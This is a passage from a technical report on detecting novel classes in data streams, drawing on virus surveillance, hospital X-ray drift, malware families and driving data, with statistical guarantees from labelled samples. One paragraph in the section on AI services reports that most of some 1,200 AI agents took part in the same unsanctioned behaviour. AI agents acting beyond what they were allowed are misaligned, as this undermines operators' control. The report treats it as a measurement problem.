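These sources don't give exact dates for 1% and 10%, but we can estimate them from the Ontario figures. The share of PJ.2.1 grew about fourfold in four weeks, so it doubled roughly every two weeks. At that rate, it would have passed 1% in mid-July and 10% around the end of August, about 45 days later. The estimate is rough because the 3.1% represents only about three of 97 specimens, which is compatible with a true share from about 0.6% to 9%. By 2 December, Goodman (2026) was reporting on the spread of PJ.2.1 in the United States, in *A new Covid-19 variant is driving up cases in the US*.

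*Monitoring SARS-CoV-2 variants with complementary surveillance systems* estimates that JN.1's doubling time in late November 2023 ranged from 8.6 to 26.4 days across regions of France. If JN.1's share doubled at the same rate, it would grow from 1% to 10% in about one month in the fastest region and three months in the slowest. A bound on α that was safe in one region could soon be far too low in another.

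A ramp can look quite different when measured in items rather than days. Ontario sequenced 97 specimens in the first of the two periods and 233 in the second. Per specimen, the share of PJ.2.1 rose about 60 times as fast as in the steepest ramp of the earlier delay calculation. Ontario's problem was therefore that it had few specimens rather than that the share rose slowly.

The Ontario data also show that the clustering measurement can confuse growth with bursts. PJ.2.1 had about three cases in one period and 30 in the next, which gives a variance-to-mean ratio of 22. This could be mistaken for bursts of about 22 cases, but growth and additional sequencing explain the increase. To measure bursts while counts are rising, analysts would have to remove the trend first, which takes more than two periods of data.

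A running total can obscure a gradual rise. In the United States, the SARS-CoV-2 variant BA.3.2 made up 5 of the 2,579 sequences counted from December to 11 February (0.19%), and 29 of the 5,238 counted by 12 March (0.55%). Its share of the 2,659 sequences added between those dates was about 0.9%. Some of the added sequences may have come from older samples, because the first detections in each country took a median of 18 days to report, and up to 123 days.

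The onset also depends on how classes are divided. According to *Genomic Surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 Variants*, BA.2.86 reached the United States in August 2023 and, counted separately from its descendant JN.1, never exceeded 3% of sequences. JN.1 has one notable additional change in the spike protein. If the two are counted as one class, that class became predominant within five months. Sources also disagree on whether JN.1 first appeared in France in August or September 2023. Software assigns the lineages, and Public Health Ontario warns that counts can change when the software is updated, so a new variant may at first be counted as an old one.

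Many variants appear long before they enter the local record, and some never enter it. *Longitudinal genomic surveillance of SARS-CoV-2 in a university microcosm* compared four years of campus samples with global data. Variants appeared in the campus samples an average of 113 days after they appeared globally, with a range of 27 to 202 days. Seven of the 24 categories in the global data never appeared in the campus samples. The lag includes both the time the virus took to reach campus and the time the survey took to find it. Shakya and colleagues found that in most American states BA.3.2 appeared in wastewater many weeks before it appeared in patients' samples.

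Variants violate the assumption that the mixture sample comes from one distribution. The sample can also be unrepresentative, because hospital patients are more likely than others to have their virus sequenced. A rise in a variant's share could then partly reflect a change in who gets tested.

### A hospital monitor during the pandemic

MMC+ is a monitoring system for medical imaging, and its test during the Covid-19 pandemic resembles a test of novel-class detection. Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues applied it to 90,581 chest X-ray examinations from Massachusetts General Hospital between July 2019 and June 2021 (*Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, 2024). The system compares the latest 30 days with a reference period from October to December 2019. It combines changes in the images, their metadata and the outputs of a classifier for nine findings, such as pneumonia and an enlarged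 heart, into one daily score. A score above 10 counts as drift.

The onset in this test was 10 March 2020, the day Massachusetts declared a state of emergency. It was not the date of the first Covid-19 patient, and the data had no label for Covid-19. Merkow and colleagues call the date a proxy and repeated the evaluation with later boundaries:

| Boundary after 10 March | Windows that should raise an alarm | Missed windows | False alarms |
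|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 479 | 27 | 0 |
| 7 days | 472 | 20 | 0 |
| 15 days | 464 | 12 | 0 |
| 30 days | 449 | 0 | 3 |

Moving the boundary by 30 days reduced the number of missed windows from 27 to 0, but it did not make the monitor any faster. The move took 30 windows out of the group that should raise an alarm, including all 27 misses. The other three then counted as false alarms. The score probably first passed 10 about 27 days after the declaration, regardless of the boundary. Part of this delay occurred because each window contains 30 days of data, so the first windows after the declaration contained mostly older examinations.

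The 713 windows in the evaluation also provide much less evidence than 713 independent windows would, because neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 days. The record has room for only about 24 windows that do not overlap, and it contains one onset. The results therefore give little indication of how often the monitor would miss a different event.

The monitor detected a broad change in who the hospital examined and how. From about June 2020, for example, the share of X-rays taken from front to back rose from under 20% to over 40%. The heart looks larger in such images, and the classifier became much worse at recognising an enlarged heart. This was a change in nominal images and involved no new class. A team that used the false-alarm guarantee with the 2019 reference sample would have got many alarms for familiar conditions. Because nobody labelled the Covid-19 cases, the study has no alien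 fraction, no measure of clustering and no record of how long the alien fraction took to reach 1% or 10%.

The effect also differed between departments. In the emergency room, the score rose sharply and stayed high. In an outpatient operating room, the number of examinations fell, recording stopped for 50 days, and the data showed no lasting drift when it resumed. A single alien fraction for the hospital would hide these differences.

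Merkow and colleagues also tested treating the new conditions as normal. When they replaced the reference period with October to December 2020, the score returned to its usual range. The monitor could then detect the next change, but its new reference sample included images of a disease that the classifier had no class for.

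## How do novel classes arrive in malware, driving and AI services?

Security companies date the malicious files they collect, so malware has better records than most of the ecological and medical cases. Analysts group files that share code or behaviour into *families*. A family absent from the training data is a novel class, and its files are aliens. The dated collections give estimates of the alien fraction and of clustering, but not of how long a new family takes to become common.

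### A year of new malware families

*BODMAS*, by Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues, describes 57,293 malicious Windows files from 581 families. The files are random monthly samples from a security company's database, taken from the end of August 2019 to September 2020. The researchers trained a classifier on the first month to separate malicious files from benign ones, then tested it on each of the next 12 months.

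They don't state how many test files came from families absent from the training month, but we can work it out from the miss rates. In October 2019, the classifier missed 3.39% of malicious files from known families, 43.04% of those from unseen families and 4.77% overall. The overall rate is a weighted average of the other two, so unseen families made up (4.77 − 3.39)/(43.04 − 3.39), or about 3.5%, of the malicious files. The same calculation gives the other months:

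| Month | Malicious files | Files from unseen families (approximate) | Share | Unseen files missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 4,549 | 158 | 3.5% | 43% |
| November | 2,494 | 99 | 4.0% | 35% |
| December | 4,039 | 72 | 1.8% | 17% |
| January 2020 | 4,510 | 152 | 3.4% | 27% |
| February | 4,269 | 137 | 3.2% | 26% |
| March | 4,990 | 167 | 3.3% | 20% |
| April | 4,640 | 236 | 5.1% | 8% |
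| May | 5,449 | 690 | 13% | 9% |
| June | 4,217 | 255 | 6% | 6% |
| July | 4,995 | 1,000 | 20% | 7% |
| August | 3,823 | 315 | 8% | 16% |
| September | 4,577 | 630 | 14% | 16% |

The share rises partly because the training data never change. A family that first appeared in November still counts as unseen the following September, so a team that retrained its classifier every month would see a smaller share. These shares also cover only malicious files. If a tenth of all files were malicious, October's 3.5% would be 0.35% of all files, close to the Finnish rate.

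The monthly counts vary far more than they would if arrivals were independent. From October to March, their variance is about 11 times their mean, and from May to September it is about 160 times. Steady growth can't explain the later figure, because the count fell by nearly two thirds in June and then quadrupled in July. The most likely explanation is that some new families arrive in *campaigns*, in which attackers distribute many similar files in a short time. But the counts combine all unseen families, so they don't show how many families arrived this way or whether others arrived gradually.

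The last column is relevant to the assumption that the alien distribution is fixed. With the same classifier and threshold, recall on unseen families was 57% in October and 94% in June. Of the months before September, the two with the most unseen files had high recall, perhaps because a few easily recognised families dominated them. A team that calibrated in June or July, when the classifier missed 6% to 7% of unseen files, would have underestimated the miss rate in August and September, which was 16%.

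Known families changed as well. Yang and colleagues found 52 files of the sfone family in the training month but 2,491 in May and June, about a quarter of all malicious files in those two months. They suspect that the burst included new variants. Over the whole year, about three quarters of the malicious files that the classifier missed came from families it had been trained on, and the rest came from unseen families.

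The mix of benign files can also change suddenly. Yang and colleagues also tested four classifiers trained on older collections, each set to flag about 0.1% of benign files. Two flagged 4.8% and 6.7% of benign files in February 2020, then 0.13% and 0.35% in March. A conformal detector whose reference sample predated February could also have flagged too many benign files that month, because the new ones were no longer exchangeable with the old ones.

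### A larger record with the duplicates removed

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) contains 3.2 million files collected over 64 weeks from September 2023. They came from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. The first 52 weeks form the training set and the last 12 the test set. The test set includes 75 malware families that have at least ten files each and are absent from the training set, or about six new families per week. Together, these families account for 2,709 files, or 0.9% of the 303,000 malicious test files.

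This share is lower than in the BODMAS data for at least two reasons. A year of training data leaves fewer families unseen than a month does, and the 2,709 files exclude new families with fewer than ten files. The true share could be much higher, since about a sixth of the malicious files in the collection have no family label.

The new families average 36 files each, but this low number may partly reflect how Joyce and colleagues sampled the files. They discarded any file that was nearly identical to one they had already chosen from the same week, so a campaign of 5,000 near-copies could appear as a single file. They also drew the same number of malicious files every week, so a week with a large outbreak looks no busier than any other. Removing near-copies makes the remaining files more independent, but it also removes most of the evidence about bursts.

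New malware can also be mislabeled as benign. Joyce and colleagues label a file benign if no antivirus product detects it at least 30 days after its first submission, so a new family that evades every product for that long enters the data as benign. If a team used those benign files as its reference sample, the sample would contain the aliens the team wanted to find. Slow detection does happen, since the researchers set aside 6,315 files that no product detected at first and that at least five products detected later.

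Their classifier did worse on the new families. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.997 on the full test set and 0.90 when the only malicious files were the 2,709 from new families. Part of that drop is due to rarity alone, because a random ranking would score about 0.5 on the full test set, where half the files are malicious, and 0.009 in the test on new families. The files that initially evaded detection were harder still. With the same benign files, the classifier scored 0.57 on these evasive files, although there were more than twice as many of them as files from new families.

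### How many families are really new?

How many malware families count as new depends heavily on what researchers compare them with. For *LFreeDA*, Li and Bertino (2025) compiled monthly samples of 1,080 to 1,618 malicious files from March to December 2024, leaving out June. In each sample after the first, 22 to 60 families, or 27% to 50% of the families in that sample, were absent from the previous one.

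A family counts as new whenever it was absent the month before, even if it had appeared earlier, so chance alone can produce many of these appearances. Suppose a family has been active for years and contributes an average of one file to each monthly sample. If its files arrive independently, it will be missing from about 37% of the samples, so about 37% of its appearances will follow a month of absence and count as new. For a family averaging two files a month, the figure is about 14%. Such small families are common. In the much larger EMBER2024 collection, 3,124 of the 6,787 families have five or fewer files.

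The share of families is also a poor guide to the share of files, which the recall guarantee depends on. Li and Bertino don't report how many files the newly observed families contributed, and half of the families could easily account for a small fraction of the files.

Android malware has longer records. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of about a million apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. About 37% are malicious, and the dataset covers 1,380 malware families. According to *CITADEL* (2025), the number of families per year in this dataset rose from 213 in 2013 to 651 in 2022.

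It also contains about 150,000 *singletons*, roughly 40% of the malicious apps. Haque and colleagues define singletons in one place as samples their labelling software could not assign to a family, and in another as families that appear only once. If each singleton is a new family, aliens are very common but never form clusters, so ECSMiner would miss all of them. If singletons belong to known families that the software failed to name, they are not aliens. Until someone examines a random sample of them, the alien fraction could be almost anything up to 40% or more.

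### Testing in time order

Most machine learning evaluations shuffle the data before splitting them into training and test sets. For malware, this lets a classifier train on files newer than the ones it is tested on. It also removes nearly all novel classes from the test. If a family has ten files and a random 80% of the data go into training, the chance that all ten end up in the test set is about 1 in 10 million. Shuffling the EMBER2024 data this way would almost certainly put at least one file from each of the 75 new families into the training set.

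*TESSERACT* (2018) identified two biases in research on Android malware: a temporal bias, which comes from ignoring the order of the files, and a spatial bias, which comes from unrealistic proportions of malicious and benign files. It mainly concluded that biased tests had hidden how classifiers perform when the data change. An extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), adds that classifiers may not perform consistently over time even with regular retraining.

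The Android collection of Haque and colleagues allows a more recent and much longer test. They trained four kinds of classifier on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year. Those two months served as a test without much change over time, since the training data included apps from before and after December 2013. The other tests used apps from 2016–2017 and from 2018–2025. With LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, the averages were:

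| Test data | Malicious apps missed | Benign apps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back months of 2013 and 2014 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The classifier became much worse at catching malware without raising more false alarms, so a team that monitored only false alarms would not have noticed the decline. Results also varied widely within each period. The 2016–2017 miss rate had a standard deviation of about 31 percentage points across years and repeated runs.

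These results don't show how much of the decline came from new families. Large changes in known families can cause a decline on their own. Li and Bertino describe a data set of seven families with files from before and after such a change. In earlier research they cite, models trained on the older files were only 42% accurate on the newer ones. A time-ordered test measures the combined effect of aliens and changed nominal items, and separating the two requires family labels.

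Putting samples in time order does not make the share of malware realistic. In 2018, *TESSERACT* listed a malware share that varies over time as work in progress. The weekly quotas in EMBER2024 fix the share at one half. Haque and colleagues aimed for the same balance in each year but could not find enough malware for some years. A test with equal numbers of malicious and benign files can show how recall changes, but it can't show how many alarms would be false in a stream where malware is rare.

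### Rare situations on the road

In 2025, the driverless-car company Waymo released its Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving, a collection of challenging situations that occur with a frequency of less than 0.03%. If this were a share of driving time, it would be less than about one second per hour. Waymo selected the situations because they were rare and difficult, so their proportions in the dataset do not show how often each kind occurs on the road.

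A rare situation is not always a novel class. A car may seldom meet debris in its lane, but if the training data include debris, the situation is nominal. A new type of delivery vehicle could be novel on its first day and common within a year. The 0.03% therefore measures rarity, not the alien fraction. To estimate the alien fraction, someone would have to compare a random sample of driving with a list of what the training data contained.

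If aliens were as rare as these situations, the recall theorem of Liu and colleagues would require about 39 billion items in each sample. A fleet of cars could record that many video frames, but frames of the same encounter, like photos in a camera trap's burst, are not independent. Separate encounters can also be dependent, because several cars may meet the same flooded road on the same day.

The false-alarm guarantee is less demanding. A large fleet could collect enough reference encounters, but the guarantee would hold only if they came from similar roads, weather and traffic.

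### New requests and shared behaviour in AI services

A service built on a general-purpose AI model has no fixed list of classes. Users can type anything, and the operator has to decide which requests belong to the same class. Suppose the operator already has a category for fraudulent messages and sees the first ones that imitate a particular bank. These messages form a novel class only if the operator keeps a separate category for each organization imitated. Two operators with identical traffic could therefore report very different alien fractions.

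The traffic is also mostly private, so outsiders depend on what operators publish. A report of a new kind of misuse shows that it happened, but outsiders can't calculate the alien fraction from it unless the operator also states how many requests it examined and how it chose them. If reviewers looked only at requests that an existing filter flagged, the count would leave out whatever the filter missed.

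Large services can collect enormous reference samples, but it is hard to make sure that the samples are purely nominal. Nobody can read millions of requests closely, and a kind of misuse that went unnoticed last month would already be in the sample.

Novel classes in AI services can also come from the model's own behaviour. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the same unsanctioned behaviour, which suggests that copies of one model can produce correlated novelties. If the correlation between the agents' outcomes were 0.5, then by the design-effect formula 1,200 agents would provide only about as much information as two independent ones. One such event is also weak evidence of how often others will occur.

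### Do published tests resemble these conditions?

Tests of new methods often leave out the rarest classes. *Phantomware* (2026), a study on detecting emerging malware campaigns, keeps 57 of the families in the BODMAS data because many of the others have too few files. The excluded families average about ten files each and make up about 90% of all families but only 9% of the malicious files. *Addressing malware family concept drift with triplet autoencoder* (2025) keeps only the seven families with more than 1,500 files and removes files whose code is compressed or encrypted.

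Researchers have practical reasons for such choices, since they can't measure recall precisely on a family with three files. But the results then apply only to large families. Li and Bertino found that their method, which updates a malware classifier without human labels, works best when each class has at least 244 files. The new families in EMBER2024 average 36 files.

Researchers who test on generated data can choose the share of novel items, and they tend to choose a high one. *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* uses a 20% share in all its tests of how well a method recognises individual novel items. It uses 5% only in its tests of drift detection, where the method has to notice that the stream has changed. Each batch has 200 items, so 5% is 10 novel items and 20% is 40.

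The following table compares these settings with field records and adds the sample size that Liu and colleagues' theorem would require, with ε and δ at 0.05 as before:

| Setting | Novel share | Items needed in each sample |
|---|---|---|
| Generated streams, novelty tests | 20% | 71,000 |
| Generated streams, lowest share in drift tests | 5% | 1.3 million |
| BODMAS, highest month | 20% | 71,000 |
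| BODMAS, lowest month | 1.8% | 11 million |
| EMBER2024, new families with ten or more files | 0.9% | 43 million |
| Finnish insect survey | 0.4% | 218 million |

The two BODMAS rows come from the same company's data within eight months of each other, but the required sample size differs by a factor of about 150, so no single test setting could represent both months. High novel shares can be realistic: rare conditions made up 22% of the dermatology cases, and unclassifiable images made up 62% of the plankton. A method tested only at a 20% novel share might therefore suit a skin clinic, but we could learn little from its results about how it would perform on the insect survey.

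Theoretical work often assumes similar conditions. In *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022) train a detector on unlabelled deployment data, assuming that each item comes independently from a mixture with a fixed share π of aliens (α in this report). Their bound on the detector's error for aliens includes a sampling-error term divided by π. For a simple enough model, the amount of data needed to keep this term small grows roughly as 1/π², as in Liu and colleagues' theorem.

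Katz-Samuels and colleagues also consider the case where later aliens differ from those in the training data, which covers part of the malware record. They exclude the case where the share of aliens is zero, reasoning that there are then no novelties to handle. But a team can easily collect its training data in a quiet month between bursts, when that share may be zero.

The timing of novel classes matters as well as their share. In the University of Ottawa thesis *Detecting Novel Concepts in Data Streams*, Gaudreault (2026) reports that often-overlooked characteristics of a stream substantially affect how well algorithms perform, which makes it hard to compare studies fairly. The experiments vary, among other things, the time between appearances of novel classes and the proportion of data available for training before the stream begins. Two papers that use the same data set can therefore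 reach different conclusions about the same algorithm if they arrange the stream differently.

None of these studies counts how often novel classes are rare, clustered or gradual across fields. The records also differ in their units (such as specimens, image bursts, patients, files and families) and in the period their training data cover, which ranges from a month to a year or more. We therefore know how often each kind of departure occurs only within individual fields, and we know very little about its frequency in driving and AI services.

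## What can be guaranteed if people label part of the stream?

A team that doesn't know α, the proportion of aliens in the stream, can ask experts to label part of the stream. Suppose a taxonomist identifies n randomly chosen specimens and finds no aliens. The probability of this is (1 − α)^n, which is below 5% if α is more than about 3/n. The team can therefore use 3/n as an upper bound on α with 95% confidence. The bound is 1% with 300 specimens and 0.1% with 3,000. It rises to about 4.7/n if the sample contains one alien and about 9.2/n if it contains four.

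Labelling part of the stream gives an upper bound on α, the proportion of aliens, which unlabelled data cannot supply. The bound requires no assumption about what aliens look like, because the taxonomist decides which specimens are aliens. The contamination tests of Vejling and colleagues can't replace it. A batch fails those tests only when there is evidence that α is above a limit, so a batch that passes may still contain many aliens.

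Random selection also keeps the bound valid under bursts and gradual change. If the taxonomist draws her specimens at random from everything the survey collected in a season, the bound holds for that collection however the aliens arrived. It doesn't carry over to the next season unless the aliens keep arriving in the same way.

The upper bound on α is rarely tight enough for the algorithm of Liu and colleagues. If the sample contains ten aliens, exactly the number expected from the true α, the bound is 1.7 times α. Even a perfect detector would then flag about 88% of nominal specimens. Getting the bound within 5% of α takes more than 1,000 labelled aliens, which is enough to measure recall directly.

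### Certifying recall with labelled aliens

To certify recall, the team fixes a threshold and then checks whether randomly drawn aliens score above it. If recall were 95% or lower, the probability that 59 aliens all scored above the threshold would be at most 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. So if all 59 do, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that recall is above 95%. The team can also use 59 aliens to choose the threshold, by setting it just below their lowest score.

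Finding 59 aliens takes 59/α random labels on average. The table compares this with the unlabelled data that Liu and colleagues' Theorem 1 requires for the same recall and confidence, with q and ε both at 2.5%:

| α | Random labels | Unlabelled items in each sample |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 590 | 1.3 million |
| 1% | 5,900 | 138 million |
| 0.1% | 59,000 | 14 billion |

The number of labels needed grows as 1/α, and the number of unlabelled items as 1/α². The numbers in Theorem 1 are higher than the algorithm needs in practice, but the earlier rough estimates for α = 1% were still 100,000 to 410,000 items for a recall of only 90%.

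Labeling takes far more time per item, however. If each identification takes five minutes, 5,900 specimens take about 490 hours. At the Finnish rate, the taxonomist would have to identify about 15,000 of the 18,279 test specimens, which would leave only about 13 aliens for the detector to find.

Fifty-nine aliens is also the minimum. A threshold with a true recall of 97% catches 59 in a row only 17% of the time, and it needs a true recall of 99.9% to pass the test 95% of the time. Allowing one miss raises the number of aliens required to 93, and allowing two raises it to 124.

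Labelling errors are a serious problem when aliens are rare. If α is 1% and the taxonomist mistakes 1% of nominal specimens for new species, about half of the specimens she labels as aliens are nominal. Most of these have ordinary scores, so even an excellent threshold would seem to miss nearly half of the aliens.

### Why labelling only the flagged items is not enough

Experts usually examine only the items that raise an alarm, which shows how many alarms are real but not how many aliens the system missed. Suppose a threshold flags 500 of 10,000 specimens, and the taxonomist finds 40 aliens among the 500. Her labels would be the same whether the other 9,500 contained no aliens (100% recall) or 400 (9% recall).

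To measure recall, she also has to label some of the 9,500. If she examines 300 of them at random and finds no aliens, up to about 1% of the 9,500, or about 95, could still be aliens, so she can only guarantee a recall of about 30%. To guarantee 95% recall, she has to rule out three or more missed aliens, which takes about 6,000 labels without finding a single alien.

### Labelling high scores more often

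A compromise is to give every item some chance of being labelled, but a higher chance to items with high anomaly scores. Each labelled alien then counts as 1/π aliens, where π was its probability of being labelled. An alien with π = 5% adds 20 to the estimated total 5% of the time and nothing otherwise, so on average it counts as one. The estimate is therefore unbiased, provided that π is above zero for every item.

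The disadvantage is high variance when an alien looks ordinary. An alien adds (1 − π)/π to the variance of the estimated total, which is zero if π is 100%, 19 if π is 5% and 99 if π is 1%. Suppose the taxonomist labels all 500 flagged specimens and each of the other 9,500 with a probability of 5%, about 975 labels in all. Suppose also that there are 40 aliens among the flagged specimens and two among the rest. The estimated total has the correct average of 42, but in any one survey it will probably be 40 or 60:

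| Missed aliens that receive a label | Probability | Estimated total | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 40 | 100% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 60 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 80 | 50% |

The standard deviation of the total is about 6, compared with about 20 if she spread the same number of labels evenly over all 10,000 specimens. Weighting by score is a good way to estimate α, but it makes the estimated number of misses less precise because fewer labels go to the specimens where misses occur. If she finds no aliens among the unflagged specimens she labels, there could still be 58 misses, and she can guarantee a recall of about 41%.

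Content drift makes this worse, because the first members of a diverging class have ordinary scores. Giving every item a minimum probability of being labelled limits the variance but uses up labels.

Some methods request labels only for uncertain items. In *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a system can request labels for up to 5% of a stream of medical images. It chooses images that fall just on the nominal side of the estimated decision boundary, then adjusts the scores of later images according to their similarity to the labelled ones. On four benchmarks, with existing annotations used in place of physicians' labels, the average share of aliens missed at a 5% false positive rate fell from 72.6% to 60.3%.

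Most of that improvement did not depend on which images received labels. When Ye and colleagues chose the images at random but used their labels in the same way, the miss rate was 62.5%. On one benchmark of tissue images, random choice did better, with a miss rate of 17.9% against 22.4%. Random labels can also be used to estimate recall. CHILD never requests labels far from the boundary, so no reweighting can account for the misses there, and the method has no recall guarantee.

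Systems that use no labels can still control false alarms. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows that detectors can collapse if they update themselves with items they have accepted, and proposes a way to set the threshold without labels. The paper proves a bound on the false positive rate, but not on the miss rate. In the experiments, the method's median recall was 67% of what an ideal threshold achieved.

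### Estimating the chance of an unseen class

A fully labelled sample, such as a training set, can be used to estimate the probability that the next item belongs to a class not in the sample. The *Good-Turing estimate*, published by I. J. Good in 1953 and also credited to Alan Turing, does this by counting the classes that occur exactly once. If n items include M_1 such classes, the probability is about M_1/n.

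*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) explains the formula as a leave-one-out test. The test removes each item in turn and counts it as a novelty if its class doesn't occur in the rest of the sample. Only items whose class occurs once meet this condition, so M_1/n is the share of items that would have been novelties.

Suppose a taxonomist has identified 2,000 specimens, with 12 species seen once and nine seen twice. The estimate is 12/2,000, or 0.6%. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, show that for large n the mean squared error is about

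(1/n) × [2M_2/n + (M_1/n)(1 − M_1/n)],

where M_2 is the number of classes seen twice, and M_1 and M_2 stand for their expected values. Using the observed counts gives a typical error of about 0.27 percentage points, so the estimate of 0.6% is informative but rough.

For the worst possible distribution, Rajaraman and colleagues put the mean squared error between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, which means a typical error of about 1.8 percentage points with 2,000 specimens. They also cite a bound by McAllester and Schapire that holds with a chosen probability. At 95% confidence, this bound guarantees nothing with 2,000 specimens, and limiting the error to 5 percentage points requires more than five million.

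The estimate is useful only if later items come from the same distribution as the sample. In the Finnish survey, it would have matched the 0.4% share of aliens in 2022 only if about 90 of the 128 classes from 2021 had occurred exactly once. A class that did not exist when the team collected the sample, such as a new malware family, does not affect the estimate.

### How bursts defeat the estimate

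Suppose the 2,000 specimens arrived in 100 bursts of 20, with each burst containing a single species, and that 12 species occurred in only one burst. Every species then has at least 20 specimens, so M_1 and the estimate are both zero. The correct calculation counts bursts instead of specimens. Since 12 of the 100 bursts came from species seen in no other burst, the next burst has about a 12% chance of coming from an unseen species.

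Pananjady and colleagues analyse a similar failure in a "sticky" stream. Each item repeats the class of the previous one with probability 1 − p; otherwise its class is drawn afresh from a very large number of equally common classes. With p = 5%, runs last 20 items on average. The expected Good-Turing estimate is at most 5%, although unseen classes make up at least 75% of the population on average. More data do not help if the number of classes is still much larger than the sample.

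Counting bursts requires knowing where each one begins and ends. Pananjady and colleagues avoid this requirement. For each item, they leave out a window of neighbouring items as well as the item itself, then check whether its class occurs outside the window. In the example, a window longer than a burst makes all 240 specimens of the 12 species count as novelties, which again gives 12%. The result is the chance that an item drawn independently of the recent past is novel. The next item in the stream is much more likely to continue the current burst.

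The mean squared error of this method is roughly proportional to the *mixing time* divided by n. The mixing time is the number of items the stream takes to become nearly independent of its current state. The proof assumes that the stream follows fixed rules, so it does not cover a class that emerges gradually.

Insect surveys can also use nets as the unit. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) covers units that can each have several features, as a net can contain several species. The number of species found in exactly one net, divided by the number of nets, estimates how many new species the next net will contain. This estimate works for bursts of any size if the nets are independent.

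### Classification with unseen classes

*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) builds the Good-Turing idea into a classifier. Conformal classification gives each item a set of possible classes that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The standard version can list only classes that appear in the labelled data, so its set is wrong whenever an item's class is new. If half of all items belong to new classes, its sets contain the correct class at most 50% of the time.

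Xie and colleagues add a "joker", a symbol that stands for every unseen class. Their method works as follows:

1. **Test whether the class could be new.** The p-value is (1 + s)/(n + 1), where s counts the training items from classes seen once that look at least as much like the common classes as the new item does. If the p-value is small, the set leaves out the joker.
2. **Test whether the class could be a known one.** If the evidence is against this but not against a new class, the set contains only the joker.
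3. **Otherwise, list the plausible known classes.** The set also includes the joker unless the first test has ruled it out.

The two tests and the ordinary classification step share the permitted error, which is 10% for a target of 90%. The proof requires all items, including those from new classes, to be exchangeable.

This guarantee does not imply good recall. In the example with 12 species seen once among 2,000 specimens, the first p-value can't exceed 13/2,001, or about 0.65%. If the team sets the error level for that test at 1%, the method always leaves out the joker and never reports a new species. It still meets the 90% target because new species are too rare to affect it much.

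The first test can guarantee recall if its error level is set low enough. To miss at most 5% of aliens on average, the error level must be at most 5% of α. With n labelled items, the p-value is never below 1/(n + 1), so the test can rule out a new class only if n + 1 is at least 20/α. This requires about 2,000 labelled items at α = 1% and 20,000 at α = 0.1%, and with fewer, every set contains the joker. These numbers are lower than 59/α because the guarantee is an average over possible samples.

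Xie and colleagues tested the method on generated data with 2,000 labelled items, where the chance of a new class ranged from 0 to about 33%. As new classes became more common, standard conformal classification fell below its 90% target, but the new method did not. They also tested both methods on photographs of 2,000 randomly chosen celebrities, with 2,000 to 6,000 labelled images and a target of 80%. The standard method fell short with the smaller samples, when many test images showed people absent from the labelled data, while the new method again met its target. In both experiments, they used cross-validation to choose how to divide the permitted error, which the proof does not cover.

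The method fails on bursts for the same reason the Good-Turing estimate does. If every species has at least 20 specimens, s is always zero, so the first test can rule out a new class for every item. Xie and colleagues leave to future work both changing distributions and classes that accumulate over time.

### Setting the threshold from human feedback

In many systems, experts already review every alarm. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) also have experts label a few randomly chosen points, and use the results to adjust the threshold. In their paper, a "false positive" is an alien that the system accepts as nominal, which this report calls a miss. Their 5% limit on false positives therefore guarantees 95% recall.

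1. At first, an expert labels every item.
2. Once the system has a threshold, the expert labels every item that raises an alarm and each of the others with probability p.
3. The system estimates the miss rate at each candidate threshold from the labelled aliens. A missed alien that received a label by chance counts 1/p times.
4. It adds a margin for sampling error, then picks the highest threshold at which the total is at most 5%.

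The system checks many thresholds and updates them continuously, so the margin has to be valid for all of them at all times. This makes it wide. With 1,000 candidate thresholds and 95% confidence, the published formula requires about 18,000 labelled aliens before any item can skip review. In their experiments, Vishwakarma and colleagues used a narrower margin, with constants they had tuned by simulation. The table shows how long the system then took to find its first usable threshold on generated data:

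| α | Items before the first usable threshold | Aliens among them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 353 |
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 |

The system needed about 354 aliens each time, so at α = 0.1% people would first have to label about 354,000 items. Checking one fixed threshold once takes only 59 aliens, but that check doesn't cover later updates or other thresholds.

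Labelling continues after that. The experiments used p = 20%, so experts labelled a fifth of the items that raised no alarm. A smaller p requires fewer labels but widens the margin. If the miss rate is 5% and p is 1%, the margin is as wide as it would be with about a sixth as many labelled aliens and no reweighting.

On generated data and standard image benchmarks, the method missed at most 5% of aliens. A fixed threshold that accepted 95% of nominal items missed far more, and a version of the method without the margin also missed more than 5%.

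Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, extend the method by retraining the anomaly score on the labelled aliens. In one comparison, this increased the share of nominal images the system accepted by more than 40% while keeping the miss rate below 5%. Their proof covers a version that estimates the miss rate only from items labelled after the latest retraining. The experiments used all past labels and a tuned margin, so they don't test that version. Yamada and colleagues also assume that the experts make no mistakes.

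### When the aliens change

Both proofs assume that items arrive independently and that the alien distribution is fixed. A gradual rise in prevalence does not change the miss rate. When aliens arrive in bursts, however, the margin is too narrow, because the formula counts 20 similar larvae as 20 independent aliens.

To handle content drift, Vishwakarma and colleagues estimate the miss rate from only a window of the most recent labelled aliens. In one experiment, they moved the aliens' scores closer to the nominal ones after 50,000 items. The miss rate then exceeded 5% until the system adapted, which took less time with a smaller window. But a window of 5,000 aliens left the margin too wide for the system to reach the best threshold, and at α = 1% even that window would span about 500,000 items.

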